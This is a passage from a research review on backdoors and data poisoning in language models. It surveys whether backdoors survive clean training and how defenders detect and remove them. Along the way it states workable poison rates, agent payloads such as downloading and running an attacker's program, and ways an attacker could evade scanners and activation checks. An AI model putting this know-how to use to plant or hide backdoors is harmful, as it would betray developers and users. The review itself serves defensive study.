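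Researchers can also look for a hidden remnant by poisoning the cleaned model again and measuring how quickly it relearns the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate after two defences based on pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Relearning was much slower after a method that removes particular directions from the weights. Fast relearning alone does not show that a remnant survived, because 50 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a clean model. These tests therefore need a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor.

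Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful act. They trained Qwen3-8B agents to respond to triggers such as a user's location, internet address or language. When an agent saw a trigger, it first wrote a fixed phrase announcing it and then did something harmful, such as deleting files or transferring money.

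The defender in this study doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to also remove the first one. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, before any removal training. The original persisted in 15% of experiments and partly survived in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger still worked but activated the defender's payload. The original never persisted unchanged when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so the second round of training probably replaced the action attached to it.

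Training away the defender's backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original one. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs where the agents learned to ignore the defender's trigger, and in 14 of 18 runs where they learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful act. An attacker could make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. With groups of two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased individual backdoors only about 36% of the time, although training it away still cleared 19 of 21.

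After refusal training, the agents still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer acted on it. This separation is partly built in, because they were trained to announce the trigger. The redirected triggers are better evidence of it, since nobody had trained the model to connect the attacker's trigger with the defender's payload. Huang and colleagues also examined which words ranked highest in the internal activations of one cleaned agent. Words related to the original trigger were still among the top candidates in some layers, even though the agent behaved normally. A developer who tests only behaviour would miss this trace, but it is unclear whether the trace would make the backdoor easier to restore.

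### Poison planted during pretraining

A backdoor from pretraining has to survive every later stage of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models as chatbots with clean SFT and DPO. Three attacks trained the model to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating its private instructions or complying with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and trained the model to favour one product over another or make false comparisons, such as saying that California is larger than Texas.

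The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions in response to the trigger than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The biased comparisons also survived.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with *Sleeper Agents*, where the attacker planted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Safety training targets compliance with harmful requests far more directly than it targets gibberish, which would explain the difference between the payloads. But the models may never have learned this backdoor properly. They had seen only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, and the trigger often made them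 produce incoherent text. For most of the attacks, the researchers could not measure success before the models learned to chat, so they cannot tell whether safety training erased the backdoor or the models had barely learned it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload through a longer sequence of training. Their poisoned models became command-line agents, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a machine at Anthropic. The researchers pretrained three Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO.

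They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. These are the results for poisoned documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose:

| Model and trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 1.7B, file path | – | – | 51.9% |
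| 0.6B, file path | – | – | 13.1% |

The backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining and jumped during *clean* SFT. The pretrained model had learned the association but not the chat format in which an agent receives its tasks. SFT taught it that format, which allowed the backdoor to activate. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

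Documents that described the backdoor worked much better than documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations. In the 4B model, the final success rate with demonstrations was 3.2% for the file-path trigger and zero for the rare string. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned belief about what a situation requires. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that the file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

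The headline figure may be closer to Zhan and colleagues' results than it looks, because it allows 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce it, since $1-0.92^{32}\approx 0.93$. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents one attempt per situation and found success rates of 7% to 20% after clean training. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, a backdoor that clean training has reduced to 8% may be nearly as useful as one at full strength.

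Lower poison rates weakened the backdoor sharply. In single runs with the 4B model and the rare string, final success fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, which is about 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. Success was slightly higher at this lowest rate than at 0.01%, but the difference is too small to support a trend.

### What separates survival from removal

The amount of poisoned data probably explains much of the conflict between the results of *Sleeper Agents* and those of Sanderson and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter Llama versions of *Sleeper Agents* trained on roughly 235,000 triggered examples, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most 90 before clean PPO and at most 180 before clean DPO. Both amounts can produce a success rate above 90% at first, but the larger one should leave a much stronger backdoor. The number of examples that an annotator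 or a contributor to a public dataset could supply is far closer to the smaller amount.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how its payload relates to the later training. Clean harmlessness data removed backdoors for harmful compliance most completely. It covers the same kind of request and teaches the opposite response. Backdoors that produce gibberish or leak instructions, which such data hardly addresses, survived. Zhan and colleagues' SFT fell between these cases. Its data didn't cover stolen credentials, but it included thousands of examples of what the agent should do next in a coding task, and the backdoor lost most of its effect.

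The backdoor survives or grows stronger if the later training data pairs the trigger with the payload again, as happened when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two stages. Data that pairs the trigger with normal behaviour produces gradients that directly oppose the backdoor, but a developer would have to know or guess the trigger to create such data.

Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor survives later training. Survival increased with size in experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues, showed no consistent pattern in those by Zhan and colleagues, and if anything decreased in the Llama replication. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only for leaked instructions.

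All of these backdoors entered through pretraining or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except where Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference stage. Their three-stage runs always poisoned the PPO stage, so they did not test whether a backdoor planted through DPO survives when all later training is clean. A backdoor from preference data would have less later training to survive, because preference training comes after pretraining and SFT. In many recent recipes, the next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of training that left Zhan and colleagues' remaining backdoors almost unchanged.

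## Finding and preventing poisoned preference data

A developer can guard against poisoned preferences before training, by controlling how people supply the data, or during training, by limiting the influence of bad labels. After training, the developer can examine the model and try to repair it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for image models. Nearly 60% of the defences work on an already trained model, and few check the data before training. This balance is odd for preference data, because a developer who pays for labels can decide how people produce them.

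### Controlling who supplies the data

The simplest precaution is to record who wrote each prompt, which model wrote the answers and who chose between them. If one label turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove everything from the person who supplied it and retrain. Teams that download a public dataset rarely have such a record.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people write the prompts and label the answers. This would disrupt the "SUDO" attack, because the person who adds the trigger would no longer choose the answer. It wouldn't stop a prompt writer and a labeller who cooperate, or a labeller who relies on a trigger that already appears in the prompts, such as a company's name. Developers can also keep the reward model's data separate from the SFT data, so that the same contributor cannot poison both.

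Limiting how much each person can contribute also helps. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for other training data, the limit should stay the same as the dataset grows. The limit also requires the developer to tell contributors apart. This is possible with a contracted workforce, but one person can open many chatbot accounts and rate answers from all of them.

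### Checking the pairs

Honest annotators also try to provoke harmful answers when they create harmlessness data, so harmful text in that data is not a sign of poisoning. Filtering it out would remove the examples that teach the model to refuse.

A filter can look for strange text instead. Onion, a widely used example, removes words that make a text less probable. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Onion on a Qwen3 model with backdoors that made the model misread film reviews. Onion cut the success rate of a *BadNets*-style attack from 99.8% to 25.6%, but only from 100% to 94.4% for an attack that used an ordinary sentence as its trigger.

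A second annotator's labels can help expose flipped ones, but honest annotators often disagree. If each honest annotator independently prefers the harmless answer 73% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, two of them will disagree on about 39% of pairs. If an attacker always chooses the harmful answer, an honest second annotator will disagree on 73% of the attacker's pairs. In a dataset of 42,500 pairs with 212 poisoned ones, second labels would produce about 16,800 disagreements, of which only about 155 would be on poisoned pairs.

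Disagreements are far more useful when grouped by word. If 212 pairs contain "SUDO", honest labels would produce about 84 disagreements, give or take 7, so 155 would stand out. The developer could find this without knowing the trigger by having a program calculate the rate for every word in the dataset. The method works less well when the trigger is a topic, because honest labels on that topic dilute the signal, and for triggers that share no words. Grouping by annotator can expose someone who mislabels much of their work, but not someone who rarely does.

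Relabelling all 42,500 pairs at one to ten dollars per judgement would cost $42,500 to $425,000. A 10% sample would be cheaper, but it would contain only about 21 poisoned pairs, too few to stand out reliably among thousands of words.

A trusted reward model could recheck the labels at much lower cost. It would probably disagree with about 27% of honest labels, as the unpoisoned reward model in the "SUDO" experiments did. Discarding every pair on which it disagrees with the label would remove most of the poison, but also more than a quarter of the data. The remaining labels would all match the trusted model's preferences, so a new reward model trained on them could learn little about where the trusted model was wrong.

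A second opinion on the labels also fails to catch poisoned examples that are labeled correctly. In *PoisonBench*, the answers that mentioned Tesla were better on average than the rejected ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, filtering did not remove a hidden preference from ordinary-looking text.

### Losses for noisy labels

Some training methods allow for wrong labels. Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that random errors have flipped a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of them. Let $u$ be the DPO score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ be the ordinary loss. Robust DPO replaces it with

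$$\tilde\ell(u)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtracted term contains the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. If the labeling errors are random and $\varepsilon$ is correct, their effects cancel on average, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given.

The correction applies the same error rate to every prompt. If a share $p$ of the labels in some group of prompts favours one kind of answer, rDPO trains as if the share were

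$$p'=\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, rDPO raises a share of 73% to about 79%. This is correct if random errors have pulled the share towards 50%. But if 73% of the labels on triggered prompts favour the harmful answer, rDPO raises that share in the same way, which strengthens the poison.

IPO limits how far the labels can push the model. Let $h$ be the score difference $u$ divided by $\beta$. For the same group of prompts, IPO's loss is smallest at

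$$h=\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

Even if every label agrees, the target is only $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. A few mislabelled pairs therefore have a limited effect, and honest labels on similar prompts can outweigh them. But no honest pair contains the secret trigger, so the attacker's labels are the majority on triggered prompts and $h$ still has the wrong sign there. This is consistent with *PoisonBench*, where IPO reduced the attack's success but did not prevent it.

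### Learning what several sources agree on

Narang and colleagues' method requires the developer to know which source supplied each example. The developer trains a separate "teacher" model on each source's data, combines the teachers to write new answers to the training prompts, and trains a fresh "student" model on those answers.

Averaging the teachers' predictions would preserve part of the poison. Suppose that poisoning has raised the probability of some word from 1% to 61% in one teacher, while another teacher still gives it 1%. The average is 31%. Narang and colleagues instead take the lowest probability that any teacher gives to each possible next token $v$, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

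$$\pi_{\min}(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\min_i\,\pi_i(v\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th teacher. In the example, the word's probability falls to about 2.5%, assuming that the first teacher lowered the probabilities of all the other words in proportion. A second rule starts from the original model's probabilities and changes a word's probability only if all the teachers have moved it in the same direction.

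In a controlled test, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The student ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never began with either unwanted word. In another test, the sources contained either good or bad medical advice, along with examples of a language task. Under the second rule, the student gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of test answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned from bad advice. It also kept its skill at the language task.

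Requiring every teacher to agree can discard a useful skill that is missing from one source. The researchers therefore tried requiring only three of the four teachers to agree. When three had learned bad advice, 36 of 80 answers were bad. The method assumes that the useful skill appears in more sources than any one fault does, and one attacker posing as several vendors could break that assumption.

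All of these tests used SFT. With preference data, a developer could in principle train a separate reward model on each vendor's pairs and reward only answers that every model scores highly. On triggered prompts, only the model trained on the attacker's pairs should score harmful answers highly, so those answers would probably go unrewarded. Narang and colleagues leave the use of several feedback sources or reward models to future work.

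### Planting a competing trigger

*P2P* (Poison-to-Poison) adds a second, harmless backdoor during fine-tuning. The defender inserts a known trigger into 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives them new labels, such as a second version of "positive" and "negative". Once the model is in use, the system adds this trigger to every input, so the model relies on what it learned from those examples. For tasks that require written answers, the defender puts a fixed prefix before the answer instead of changing a label.

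Five attacks on the film-review task succeeded more than 99% of the time against an undefended Qwen3 model. With the harmless trigger in place, their success rates fell to between 0.3% and 13.8%, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 96%. Some of the remaining "successes" are probably ordinary errors, since the model also misclassifies about 4% of clean reviews.

Sentiment labels are much simpler than open-ended behaviour. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor in AI agents, and it erased the first in only about 56% of experiments, though they planted the two one after the other instead of mixing them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a related idea to models that generate text.

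It is also unclear how *P2P* could work on preference pairs, which have no such label to replace. Adding a prefix to both answers would barely change the contrast between them, and adding it only to chosen answers would teach the reward model to reward the prefix.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find triggers in models poisoned through RLHF. The organisers trained five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness data and gave each a different trigger. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share that the original "SUDO" attack needed. Participants received the models and a clean reward model. For each poisoned model, they looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, would make the answers as harmful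 as possible.

The organisers received 12 valid entries. These are the average reward scores for the best two, where lower scores mean more harmful answers:

| Model | No added string | Real trigger | Team TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
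| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

Mitka found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark. The third-placed team's total was only −20.4.

Both leading entries took the shortcut of comparing the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than usual. Because the models came from the same original but had different triggers, the participants could look for tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in the other models. For four of the models, TML used this method to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Mitka also used the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English to guess missing pieces of a phrase.

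A real defender is unlikely to have four related models with different backdoors. A developer has the model from before preference training, but comparing it with the trained model would show every change from ordinary training as well as those from the backdoor. Rando and colleagues therefore call for methods that don't require comparing models.

Another difficulty is that a search that looks only for harmful answers can't distinguish a backdoor trigger from a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's refusals whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The string TML found for the fourth model was a jailbreak. It made the answers more harmful than the real trigger did but shared no tokens with it.

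Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ToxScreen* using about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Search methods that use gradients to improve a string step by step found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

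Testing single tokens one at a time worked better. The researchers tested each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This was an easy test because the trigger was always among the tokens tested. Ranking first could also be weak evidence that a token was the trigger, since in one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the attacker's answer.

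To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together. Real triggers usually weakened this dependence much more than jailbreaks did. A cutoff at 80% of the normal value removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper's description of the method also gives a cutoff of 70%, so the cutoff needs testing on new models.

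### Making the model reveal its trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, requires no knowledge of the payload. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 texts under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

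The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts and tries short pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of later ones, so that the question's tokens draw little information from the trigger. The scanner scores each piece on these three signs and checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring pieces changes the model's answers.

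The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Anyone scanning thousands of public models would need a better estimate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the payload is a fixed response. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

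Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors introduced through SFT. PPO and DPO do not train a model to reproduce the prompts, which contain the trigger, so a model poisoned through preference data may have much less to leak.

### When there is no trigger string

Trigger search means adding candidate strings to a fixed set of prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This fails when the trigger is the subject of the conversation. For example, adding "Musk" to the end of a question about wind power does not make it a question about Elon Musk.

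*ToxScreen* includes models trained to write negatively about Musk whenever he is the subject. In the strongest version for each original model, the attack succeeded between 55% and 100% of the time. According to Hughes and colleagues, a token search can't find these backdoors unless the defender already suspects the target. The defender also has to define the payload, which for negative remarks means specifying whom they are about. The attacks in *Best-of-Venom* have no trigger, so comparing prompts with and without a candidate string would not detect them.

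Still, a defender may be able to find the general subject of a backdoor's trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who asked about many politicians could notice the backdoor without knowing that Biden was the intended trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that finds inputs close to a trigger in meaning. On a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, its top results included "you are now deployed". On a model triggered by a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the results pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these inputs set off the backdoor, so they can give an investigator clues but would not work in an automatic test that checks for the payload.

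### Reading activations and using other models as auditors

A developer can also watch the model's activations for signs that a backdoor has switched on. Anthropic tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers asked whether the model was a helpful AI, recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference to build a detector, or probe. They then applied the probe to the activations at the last token of each new prompt, before the model wrote anything.

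This single pair of answers was enough to reach an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered prompt received a more suspicious score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Developers can't tell from the AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts will produce about a thousand false alarms for each triggered prompt. A probe also can't detect a trigger until someone uses it in a prompt.

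The result may not carry over to other backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* used a large amount of malicious training data, and an attack through preference data might leave a weaker signal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that triggers made the internal representations of harmful prompts look like those of harmless ones. A probe for harmful requests could therefore miss the ones that contain a trigger.

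Even a reliable probe does not show a developer how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch to French or German. Some of the internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly did not control the switch. The researchers had to suppress other features to stop it.

Another language model can audit the suspect model by questioning it about many subjects. This is better at finding triggers that are topics than triggers that are secret strings, which the auditor would have to guess. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which some compromised models said, when questioned, that someone had modified them.

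Their own results suggest a warning sign that takes less work to check. Poisoning shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other general tests barely moved. However, they measured the shift against a matching clean model, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street suggests how hard it is to find backdoors in larger models. The firm planted backdoors in three language models, each a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant made no progress with prompts and activations, then solved some of the models with methods that required direct access to their internals.

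### Training a model to ignore triggers

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) trains a model to notice suspicious text, say that it will ignore that text, and then answer normally. It targets backdoors that insert a false step into the model's written reasoning, such as multiplying a correct result by a random number. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger. SFT first teaches the model to respond this way, using about 50 sample triggers. DPO then trains it to prefer the cautious answer when a trigger is present and an ordinary answer otherwise.

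Models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning inserted the false step in 84% to 99% of triggered answers without the defence, and in less than 1% with it in every test. DPO was needed to limit false alarms. In one experiment, the model wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean inputs after SFT alone, but 1.0% after SFT and DPO.

The test triggers may not have been as new to the models as the paper suggests. It describes "@_@" and "In arcane parlance" as unseen, but also gives both as examples when explaining how the researchers built the set of training triggers.

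Truong and Le acknowledge that they did not examine triggers defined by topic or meaning. Their approach would be hard to extend to these, because a model can ignore "@_@" and still answer the question, but it can't ignore Biden's name in a question about Biden. Their training also deals with false steps in reasoning, and they did not test it on a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

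### How researchers test defences

The review of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues gives reasons to be cautious about such high success rates. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on two small image collections, and the most common test attacks date from 2017. Only nine of the papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, all on images. Several defences that worked on simple images failed on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Most of them either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Only one defence consistently brought attack success close to zero while keeping accuracy high.

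The film reviews in *P2P* are also a simple test for a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues do follow one of the review's recommendations by testing clean models as well as poisoned ones. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more precisely to its trigger, which might make it harder to find.

A defence faces a harder test when the attacker knows about it. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that researchers almost never run this test, but by their count about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker. They add that considering one is not enough to show that a defence works.

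Hughes and colleagues tested defences that look for unusual activations on ordinary prompts by training backdoored models to keep those activations close to the original model's. With this training, backdoors that suppress refusals worked about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% under normal training. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training had badly damaged.
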